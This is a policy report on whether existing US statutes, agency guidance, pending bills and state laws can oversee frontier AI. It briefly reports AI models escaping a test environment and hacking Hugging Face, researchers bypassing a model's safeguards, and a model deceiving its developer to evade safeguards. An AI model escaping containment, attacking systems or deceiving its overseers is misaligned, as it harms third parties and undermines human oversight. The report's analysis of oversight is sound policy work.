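# Governing Frontier AI Through Existing Statutes and Agency Guidance

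## Statutes, rules, guidance and what frontier AI oversight requires

Frontier AI usually refers to general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, so a model that qualifies today will stop qualifying as stronger ones appear. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models.

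As of December 2026, the US Congress has passed no general statute on how companies may build or release frontier AI models. But federal agencies administer many older statutes, on consumer protection, exports, medicines, banking and other subjects, and they routinely publish guidance, which explains how they read those statutes or plan to enforce them. Guidance is quick to write and needs no vote in Congress, so it is an obvious candidate for overseeing a technology that changes every few months. Whether it can provide that oversight depends on its legal force, which depends on where an agency gets its power.

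### How an agency acts

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. According to *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023), Congress usually defines the key terms, which sets the limits of the agency's authority, and the agency then writes regulations precise enough for companies to know what they must do. Sometimes Congress also lets the agency decide part of what a term covers. The federal pesticide statute, for example, lets the head of the agency that administers it declare an organism to be a "pest". Congress has given no agency that kind of power over the term "frontier AI".

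An agency can act under its statute in three main ways. It can make a legislative rule, a regulation with the force of law for everyone it covers. It can issue an order, which settles the position of a particular party. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, also treats granting or refusing a license as an order. The agency can also publish guidance, which does not itself bind the public. An interpretive rule gives the agency's reading of a statute or regulation, and a policy statement describes how the agency plans to use its discretion.

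Suppose a statute forbids the sale of "unreasonably dangerous ladders" and lets an agency set standards for them. The agency first makes a legislative rule that every ladder must hold 300 pounds. A shop that then sells a ladder that holds only 250 pounds has broken the law, and the agency doesn't have to show that the ladder was dangerous. Next, the agency publishes an interpretive rule stating its view that a step stool is a "ladder". If it later sues a seller of step stools, it has to persuade the judge that the statute itself covers them, because the interpretive rule adds nothing to what Congress wrote. Finally, the agency issues a policy statement that inspectors will look first at ladders over ten feet. The statute still covers shorter ladders, and the agency can still act against a shop that sells unreasonably dangerous ones.

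To make a legislative rule, an agency normally has to go through notice and comment. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that cites its legal authority and either gives the text of the proposal or describes the issues. Anyone may then submit written data, views or arguments. The agency must consider these comments, answer the significant ones, and publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

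The rulemaking procedure is slow. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite agency estimates ranging from six months to more than four years for a rule, with internal averages of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. A rule started that month would be finished in about October 2027 at the Transportation Department's average pace, or in late 2029 at the FDA's. An agency may skip the procedure for "good cause", such as a national-security emergency, but it has to justify doing so.

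Guidance does not have to go through these steps, because the APA exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy from notice and comment unless another statute requires it. The leading case is *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*. In 2006 the Labor Department told the mortgage industry that loan officers did not qualify for overtime pay. In 2010 it reversed that interpretation without asking for comments. The industry's trade association sued, citing appeals-court decisions that required notice and comment before an agency could change a settled interpretation of its own regulation. In 2015 all nine Supreme Court justices rejected that doctrine, reasoning that because the APA does not require notice and comment to issue an interpretive rule, it does not require the procedure to revise one.

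The Court also said that interpretive rules "do not have the force and effect of law". Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result, worried that judges who defer to an agency's readings in effect make them binding. For readings of statutes, the Court has since addressed much of that concern in *Loper Bright* (2024), where it told judges to find a statute's best reading themselves. An agency can therefore publish or reverse its view of the law quickly, but a company that ignores that view breaks no law if the company is right about the statute.

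### Orders and voluntary commitments

News coverage of AI policy tends to lump guidance together with orders to a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to notify one company that it needs an export license for a given item or transaction. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of that summer, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, under threat of criminal penalties. Such a letter binds its recipient at once but leaves other developers unsure of their own position, whereas guidance informs a whole industry without binding anyone in it.

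In a voluntary commitment, companies make promises about their own conduct, and no agency interprets any law. A clear recent example is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Such promises can still have legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, urges companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they are telling Congress and regulators.

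In practice, the categories overlap. Anthropic got its models back almost three weeks after the June letter, once it had promised, among other things, to give the government access to future models before release. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls by order if Anthropic broke its promises. Conner objects to the current federal arrangements because they are voluntary "in name only".

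### Six oversight tasks

"Oversight" is a broad term, so this section divides it into six tasks a regulator would have to be able to do. Together they cover most of what the current federal proposals would require, and the events of 2026 give a reason for each.

1. Learning who is training what. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and research tools. One of the two was an unreleased research prototype. A regulator that watches only products on the market would not have known it existed. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained with a coalition of other organisations that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do.

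2. Testing before release. Commerce acted against Anthropic in June because Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, a model already in customers' hands. How much that finding mattered is disputed: Anthropic's own tests showed that weaker models could produce the same results. Outside testing before launch would have allowed the two sides to have that argument while no customer yet depended on the model.

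3. Setting safety and security requirements. The OpenAI models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in one piece of software around the test environment. How strong such an environment must be is a technical question that each developer currently answers for itself, and a test result means little until someone has decided what counts as a pass.

4. Blocking or withdrawing a model. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. Once a developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, copies sit on other people's machines and nobody can call them back. For open models, then, the power to block is worth having only before release.

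5. Receiving incident reports. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and began to contain it before learning that OpenAI's models were responsible. A duty to report quickly to a central body would shorten that interval, and it would let the regulator warn other developers whose test environments use the same software.

6. Penalising breaches. Without penalties the other five tasks depend on goodwill. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the biggest stock-market listings in history would really restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense.

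Overseeing frontier AI involves tasks that require different kinds of legal power. An agency can use a nonbinding document to ask for information or describe good testing, but not to fine a company or take a model off the market.

### An invented statement and two claims

Suppose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of US consumer-protection law, published the following policy statement, which is invented for illustration.

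> The Commission considers it an unfair practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act to release a general-purpose AI model with advanced hacking ability unless parties independent of the developer have tested it first. The Commission will apply this view when deciding which cases to bring.

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress wrote those words decades before anyone trained a language model, and they do not mention software or testing. The first sentence of the statement interprets the statute, much as an interpretive rule would, while the second announces how the FTC will use its discretion. Real guidance often mixes the two. Neither sentence creates a testing requirement the way a legislative rule could. The FTC thinks releasing an untested model is illegal, but it would still have to prove its case against a developer that did so.

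People who say that existing law is enough for frontier AI may be making either of two claims. The strict claim is that guidance alone is enough. Agencies publish their readings of current statutes, companies follow them, and the six tasks get done without a new statute, a new legislative rule or an order. Under *Perez*, guidance has no legal force, so the strict claim is a prediction that companies will follow it anyway.

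The weaker claim is that guidance works when the agency backs it with its existing powers to issue orders, grant or refuse licenses, and sue. This version depends much more on law, because the old statute has to contain the power and a court has to accept that the power covers AI models. Van Arsdale and Frazier warn that defining "frontier AI" could plausibly fall under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for agency powers of vast economic or political significance.

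The June letter gives the weaker claim some support, since the Commerce Department used an export statute to get a frontier model withdrawn and extract promises of early access. But it did so without guidance. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the department has given no criteria for when it would reimpose the controls, which guidance would supply. The episode is good evidence that old statutes contain strong powers, but it doesn't show much about whether publishing an interpretation of them has any effect.

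### Where Congress stands

None of the main frontier AI bills had become law by early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from 23 July. The original text, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with heavier duties for larger developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it, and the Democrat Lori Trahan was among its cosponsors. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in late August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September committee markup and for new language on containing models during tests. By December Trahan had produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026),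 in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the revision as creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but setting no binding federal safety standards.

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also dates from 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use it (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, explains as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) lists kill-switch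 proposals among the AI bills still in committee as the next Congress approaches. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is a separate bill, which he tried and failed to advance by unanimous consent in September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 stalled in the Senate on 29 September, but it was not voted down. Warner asked to pass it by unanimous consent, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) explains that one senator's objection is enough to defeat such a request. Under the bill, Roll Call reported, an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before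 release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in immediate danger. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

Disagreement over state law has been a major obstacle to a Senate deal on AI safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft under negotiation in mid-September would have created a duty of care, given the federal government power to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. ARI's coalition asked senators to leave the states free to go further. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

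Two newer proposals go further than any of these, and neither would preempt stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current proposals.

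Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, which improves the odds of passage, though President Trump could still veto the bills. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, regulators would be working largely from older statutes until mid-2028, because most of the act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

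## Which existing statutes reach frontier AI, and what they leave out

Agency guidance has to interpret a duty that the law already imposes. In the ladder example, the agency could publish a view about step stools because Congress had already banned the sale of dangerous ladders. Many of the federal statutes that people propose for frontier AI contain no comparable ban. They give the President or an agency the power to do things like demand information or stop a foreign transaction. An agency can publish its reading of such a statute, but developers have no duty under it until the government uses that power.

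The broadest duty that already applies to AI developers is in Section 5 of the FTC Act.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Congress passed the FTC Act in 1914 and added the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. It kept the wording general because, as the FTC recalled in a 1980 policy statement on unfairness, it expected any list of unfair practices to go out of date quickly. The ban covers most businesses, but the U.S. Code (2018) exempts banks, federal credit unions, common carriers and airlines, among others, and the act also leaves out genuine nonprofits. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre, agrees that companies selling AI generally fall under the FTC's authority.

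The FTC enforces Section 5 case by case. It serves a complaint on the company, holds a hearing at least 30 days later and, if it finds a violation, orders the company to stop. The company can then ask a federal appeals court to set the order aside. The FTC can also ask a judge for an injunction when it has reason to believe a company is breaking the law or about to. In principle, it could therefore act before a model's release.

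The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties when a company violates a final order, or knowingly does something the FTC has already condemned in a contested order against someone else. It can also seek penalties for knowing breaches of its rules, but Congress expressly excluded interpretive rules from that power. The statutory maximum of $10,000 per violation has risen above $50,000 with inflation adjustments, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. At $50,000 a day, a year-long breach would cost a little over $18 million, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

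A separate provision, Section 6(b), lets the FTC require companies to hand over confidential business information for an industry study, even if the agency suspects no wrongdoing. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 paper from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), identifies these studies as a possible way to track who is building models.

### A broken promise and no promise

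To prove deception, the FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Suppose Lab A publishes a safety policy promising that outside experts will test every new model for hacking ability before release, then releases a model that no outsider has tested. In its 1983 statement on deception, the FTC listed "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it had found deceptive, and Lab A's conduct looks similar. The FTC would have difficulty showing that the promise was material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices. Someone who pays for a chatbot to tidy spreadsheets would probably have bought it anyway, whereas a hospital choosing a model to run on its own network might not have. The wording would also matter a lot, since a lab that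 says it "aims to" test its models has promised very little.

Lab B has no safety policy and has never mentioned testing. The FTC could argue that selling a model implies that it is reasonably safe, but the Commission rejected that kind of argument in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, recounts that FTC staff wanted to treat the manufacturer's silence as deceptive for the same reason. The Commission replied that this would expand deception "virtually without limits" and accepted a claim of unfairness instead.

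Deception law is therefore harder on Lab A than on Lab B, because only Lab A made a promise. That gives companies a reason to keep their safety policies vague. Lab A could also avoid the problem next time by stating prominently that no outsider has tested the model. The notice would inform the lab's customers, but it wouldn't protect a hospital that criminals hack with the model's help. To address harm to third parties, the FTC has to use its unfairness authority, which is why the example statement relies on it.

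### The example statement under the unfairness test

The modern unfairness test began as guidance in the FTC's 1980 statement, and in 1994 Congress wrote a version into the statute as a limit on the agency. To establish that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

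The example statement would treat it as unfair to release a model with advanced hacking ability without outside testing. The easiest part to prove is that victims could not reasonably avoid the harm. They may never have heard of the developer, and a hospital patient can't choose which models criminals use. In 1980, the FTC observed that consumers could in theory hire independent experts to test every product in advance, but that this would be too expensive for individuals to be practicable.

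Substantial injury is harder to show. The 1980 statement rules out "merely speculative" harm, although a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough, as can a small harm to many people. The injury also has to be traceable to the developer, even though a criminal carries out the attack. *FTC v. Neovi* is a useful precedent. In 2010, a federal appeals court held the company liable for unfairness because its website let fraudsters create cheques on the bank accounts of people who weren't its customers.

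But the cheque website did little to verify its users, and large-scale fraud followed. Under the example statement, the FTC would have to show that the lack of outside testing, and not just the release of a capable model, made injury likely. A developer that had tested the model carefully in-house would answer that outsiders would have found nothing new. OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is good evidence that frontier models can cause concrete harm. But this happened during a test before release, so it is weaker evidence about the practice the statement describes.

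Weighing the benefits would require numbers that nobody has. Suppose outside testing costs $5 million and delays the release by a month that is worth $100 million to the model's users, and the feared outcome is a wave of attacks costing $20 billion. Testing is then worth its cost if it lowers the probability of those attacks by a little more than half a percentage point. The FTC would need evidence of a reduction that large, and the developer would argue that there are other costs, since paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate also count under the 1980 statement.

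The FTC could not fill these gaps by citing public concern about AI. The 1994 amendment lets the agency consider established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the primary basis for that finding.

The closest model for enforcing the example statement is the FTC's long campaign of data security lawsuits, which argued that failing to take reasonable security measures was unfair to consumers. LawAI reports that the vast majority of these cases settled, with companies agreeing to adopt security practices and accept outside audits. In several cases, companies also had to delete models they had developed with illegally collected data. A similar campaign could impose testing on AI developers one at a time. LawAI describes this as a possible stopgap but not a lasting substitute for licensing.

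The FTC would have a decent case against a developer that skipped testing altogether and whose model was then used in real attacks, but a weak one against a careful developer with no known victims. Yet the statement is meant to work before anyone has been hurt, when the evidence is thinnest. Even if it held up in court, it would require developers to test their models without requiring the models to pass.

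### The FTC's proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC has proposed a policy statement on AI, but it is about political bias rather than safety. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the agency to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deception displaces state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, but it missed the deadline and released a proposal on 1 July, after a 2-0 vote. Some websites, including AI Law Wiki in *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026*, wrongly report that the FTC issued the statement on 11 March.

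The FTC reasons that AI companies present their systems as tools that faithfully pursue the user's goal, so a company that secretly steers outputs toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving users. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that ordinary hallucinations, the false answers that models produce by mistake, would not count as deception under this theory. A company could also protect itself by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what users expect, which a line in the terms of service might not do.

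Moriarty, who advised a previous FTC chair, notes that this reasoning could apply beyond ideology. Users may also expect a chatbot to keep their data reasonably secure, or to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's. A later Commission could build on the same theory, though Moriarty also points out that it relies on implied promises, much like the argument rejected in *International Harvester*. The FTC took no position on whether the conduct might also be unfair.

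The FTC (2026) also argued in its proposal that a federal regulatory scheme preempts, or overrides, state law to the extent that the two conflict, using Colorado's AI statute as its example. Congress can preempt state law expressly, but the FTC concedes that the FTC Act doesn't do so. Congress can also take over a whole field, such as nuclear safety. Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, observes that Congress has not done this for consumer protection, where every state has its own laws and the FTC often works with the states to enforce them.

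The remaining ground for preemption is conflict, which exists when a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Colorado's original statute, which the legislature has since replaced with a revised version, required measures against algorithmic discrimination. A developer might adjust a hiring model's scores to comply with such a requirement. Under the FTC's theory, customers who expected the most accurate scores would not be getting them, but the developer could obey both laws by telling them about the adjustment. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think the FTC could still argue that such statutes obstruct the FTC Act by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. Moriarty considers even that argument difficult, and adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, once called obstacle preemption "an incoherent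 doctrine".

Opposition came from groups that seldom agree about regulation. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) had argued in March that Section 5 by its own terms preempts no state law. Jung, a lawyer there, thinks preemption would require the FTC to make a legislative rule through a special procedure that could easily take several years. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) adds that only Congress can decide to preempt state AI laws, and that a company which obeys a state consumer-protection law isn't deceiving anyone. ICLE favours uniform federal rules over differing state ones, but it found no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

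Another objection is constitutional. ICLE argues that the First Amendment protects choosing training data and shaping a model's answers because these are editorial judgments. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would likely reply that it would be policing misleading commercial claims about a product, which the First Amendment does not protect.

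The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to have been finalized. Comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the official record still listed it as a proposal with no effective date.

Even a final version would do little for frontier oversight, because it would push companies to disclose how they steer their models but would not get anyone to test a model or report an accident. The FTC's leadership also doesn't seem eager to take on that oversight. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions.

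### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the President steer domestic industry for "national defense", a term whose definition Congress has repeatedly widened. Section 705 authorises the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Section 705 is the strongest existing basis for learning which developers are training which models, and it applies even to companies that sell nothing to the government.

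President Biden used the Defense Production Act in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use foundation models." The initial threshold was a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to report on the training and its security, on who held the model's weights and how those weights were protected, and on the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Commerce began requiring reports by late January 2024, before it had published any rule.

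In September 2024 the department proposed a legislative rule to formalize the reporting system. It would have required quarterly reports from developers planning training runs above the threshold and from owners of very large computing clusters. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry groups had questioned the order's legality. One argument was that the act is about production, not restriction. LawAI found the published arguments legally dubious but agreed that the order used Section 705 unusually. A permanent peacetime reporting duty was new. Commerce had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of particular industries, and its last survey of the AI sector was in 1994.

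The episode shows that the executive branch can make developers report without a new statute, though it did so through binding demands rather than guidance.

Applying other parts of the act to AI is more speculative. Title I lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which could in theory include reserving scarce AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions. LawAI calls that an unprecedentedly aggressive use of a power that presidents have not exercised since the Cold War. Section 708, which is milder and perhaps more useful, gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. It could cover a joint promise to share safety research or slow down training.

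Congress must also renew the act periodically. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so any later use of these powers depends on a further extension.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or a foreign national. The President must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The President could use the act to set conditions on foreign business, such as requiring an American lab to pass a safety evaluation before it sells subscriptions overseas. The act gives the President much less power over a lab that sells only to Americans.

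In January 2024 the Biden administration's Commerce Department used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to propose that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are and report transactions that could let those customers train a model capable of malicious hacking. The proposal relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

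The act exempts "information" and "informational materials", and nobody knows whether a court would count model weights as either. The Supreme Court has also shown that it will enforce the act's limits, ruling in 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs. Like Section 705, the act imposes no standing duty that guidance could interpret.

Some proposals stretch the law further by relying on Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President, in an emergency, close any device that emits certain radio frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Most computers and data centers arguably fit that description. No president has used the section, and LawAI doubts that courts would let a president use it for a programme of AI oversight. Export-control law, which Commerce used against Anthropic in June, is a far more practical source of licensing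 power.

### Federal money

The government can also set conditions when it buys AI. The Procurement Act lets the President "prescribe policies and directives" for federal purchasing. Courts have generally upheld conditions with a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency, a standard LawAI describes as lenient. A standard contract clause could therefore require outside testing, incident reports or secure storage of weights. The executive has less freedom with grants, because Congress ultimately holds the power to attach conditions to them.

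President Trump has already used federal purchasing to influence how models behave. Executive Order 14319 barred agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". A safety condition could likewise restrict which models agencies buy.

The government can also turn guidance into an obligation by attaching it to funding. Under the 2023 executive order, the White House published a framework encouraging companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers. The framework itself was voluntary, but recipients of federal research funding were to follow it as a condition of the money. But a lab with enough private revenue may refuse the money. The government could partly address this by forbidding its contractors to deal with labs that ignore the conditions. LawAI considers this approach novel but likely to survive in court.

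### Sector statutes

Industry-specific statutes contain many duties that guidance can interpret. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids discrimination against an applicant in "any aspect of a credit transaction", and an agency can explain how that applies when a bank uses AI to score loans. But the duty falls on the lender, not on the company that trained the model. Medical device law similarly depends on a product's intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer can stay outside most of these statutes while its customers fall under them.

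Weapons laws come closer to covering the dangers people worry about in frontier models, but they require a guilty state of mind. The federal biological weapons statute punishes anyone who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon or knowingly helps a foreign state or organisation do so. A developer that releases a general-purpose model without testing it usually doesn't know that anyone will misuse it, or who would.

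The table sets these statutes against the six oversight tasks.

| Statute | Learn who is training what | Test before release | Set requirements | Block or withdraw | Receive incident reports | Penalise breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Industry studies | Through settlements | Case by case | Injunction or order | Through settlements | Mostly after an earlier order |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, on demand | Can demand results, not tests | Voluntary agreements | Untried in theory | Yes, on demand | For refusing to report |
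| Emergency powers act | Foreign customers | Condition of foreign deals | Foreign deals only | Foreign deals only | Foreign deals only | Yes |
| Federal contracts and grants | Recipients only | Recipients only | Recipients only | Can refuse to buy | Recipients only | Loss of contract or funds |
| Sector statutes | No | For some products | For particular uses | For particular uses | In some sectors | Yes, usually the user of the model |

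Only the FTC Act and the sector statutes contain standing duties that an agency could interpret without first issuing an order, making a rule or signing a contract. The strict claim, that guidance alone is enough, therefore depends almost entirely on those statutes.

### Two surveys from 2024

Two 2024 surveys of existing authority appear to disagree. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, from the Center for American Progress and the regulatory policy group Governing for Impact, found much authority that agencies had not yet used. It recommended specific actions under statutes on work, education, housing and finance. LawAI asked whether current law would let the government track and license advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models. Its short answer was "no", and it thought a comprehensive system would probably need substantial new legislation.

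The two findings are compatible because they concern different problems. An employer that uses AI to monitor workers already has duties under labour law, and an agency can explain how those duties apply to AI monitoring. A lab training a model that might help someone attack a power grid has no comparable regulator. So the fact that agencies have a lot of unused authority over how AI is used is only weak evidence that the government can oversee frontier development.

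LawAI's survey was also deliberately overinclusive, listing authorities that the government was unlikely to use or that would face serious legal challenges. Its failure to find a complete system is therefore more convincing than the same result would be from a survey of only the obvious statutes.

### What California and New York require

State legislatures have started to write the duties that existing statutes leave out. EPIC counts AI legislation in more than half the states. Most of it covers particular uses of AI, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers.

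California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the most duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act protects employees who raise concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

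New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

Federal guidance could not impose these duties. The FTC can pursue Lab A for breaking its safety policy if the agency proves that the promise mattered to consumers, but it has no deception case against Lab B for never writing a policy. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it has no framework, like Lab B, or fails to follow its own, like Lab A, whether or not any customer cared. The state laws could also strengthen Section 5, because the frameworks they require developers to publish are public statements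 that the FTC can hold them to.

Neither state law requires outside testing or lets officials block a release, and developers largely write their own safety standards. Under California's definition of a critical safety incident, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. July's intrusion at Hugging Face would therefore have to qualify some other way, for example because a model had deceived its developer to get around safeguards.

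SB 53 leaves a role for federal guidance. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to comply by following the designated document, but if it makes that choice and fails to follow the document, it violates SB 53.

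## Why companies follow guidance that does not bind them

Companies are free to disregard federal guidance, except in special cases like California's designation clause, but makers of drugs, cars and pesticides often treat it as if it were law. The strict claim that guidance alone is enough for frontier AI assumes that AI developers would do the same. Whether they would depends mostly on what the agency can give them or take away.

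### Parrillo's interviews

The most detailed evidence comes from *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, a 2019 article by Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo. It grew out of a 2017 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. About half worked in industry, a quarter were career agency officials, and most of the others came from advocacy groups and unions. Of the 100 people outside the agencies, 58 were former officials.

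The interviews covered eight fields. Roughly a quarter of the interviewees were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and another quarter on the FDA, with smaller groups for workplace safety, energy, farming, aviation, federal health programmes and banking. Parrillo found interviewees by asking each one for more names, and let the conversations range freely. This is a sensible way to learn about unwritten habits, but it can't show what percentage of companies follow guidance. AI was not one of the eight fields, so applying the findings to frontier labs takes some guesswork.

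Much of the earlier debate followed a 1992 article by the law professor Robert Anthony, who thought agencies often meant to coerce companies while pretending their guidance was optional. Parrillo agreed that companies often have no practical choice, but found little bad faith. The pressure usually comes from the regulatory scheme Congress set up, and it affects companies whatever officials intend. It is strong where companies need the agency's approval, deal with it constantly, employ many compliance staff or face costly enforcement. Where these conditions are weak or absent, companies are much more likely to ignore guidance.

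Only four interviewees gave the possibility that a court would defer to the agency's reading as a reason to follow guidance. The end of that deference in *Loper Bright* may therefore have reduced the practical force of guidance less than the decision's legal importance suggests.

### Needing the agency's approval

A pesticide maker can't sell a new product until the EPA registers it. The agency publishes guidance on which safety studies to run and how. No statute or legislative rule requires a company to run them that way, but a company that follows the guidance gets an answer faster and knows that the EPA will accept its methods. An EPA official told Parrillo that once a product is registered, the manufacturer can answer a new request with "thanks, we're not interested". The EPA can cancel a registration only through a lengthy proceeding.

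A delayed approval can hurt a company as much as a refusal. Car makers need an EPA certificate before they ship a new model, and a wait of a year or two is enough for a competitor to get ahead, so they do what the certifying office wants. Pulp and paper mills also need EPA permits, which they renew every five years. But a mill that applies on time keeps its old permit until the new one arrives, and a former senior EPA official said that mills push back against the agency much harder than car makers do.

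A frontier developer is in an even better position than the pulp mill, because it needs no general federal permit to release a model, so the FTC can't delay a release by withholding approval. If Congress passed Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would study the approving agency's guidance as closely as pesticide makers study the EPA's.

The Commerce Department's export authority, which it used against Anthropic in June, is the closest thing to an approval power today. If Commerce published its views on outside testing, a developer would be foolish to ignore them. The FTC can't use that authority on its own, but agencies sometimes help each other. One of Parrillo's interviewees described a bank regulator that refused to let a bank grow until the bank settled with a different agency.

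### Inspectors and compliance staff

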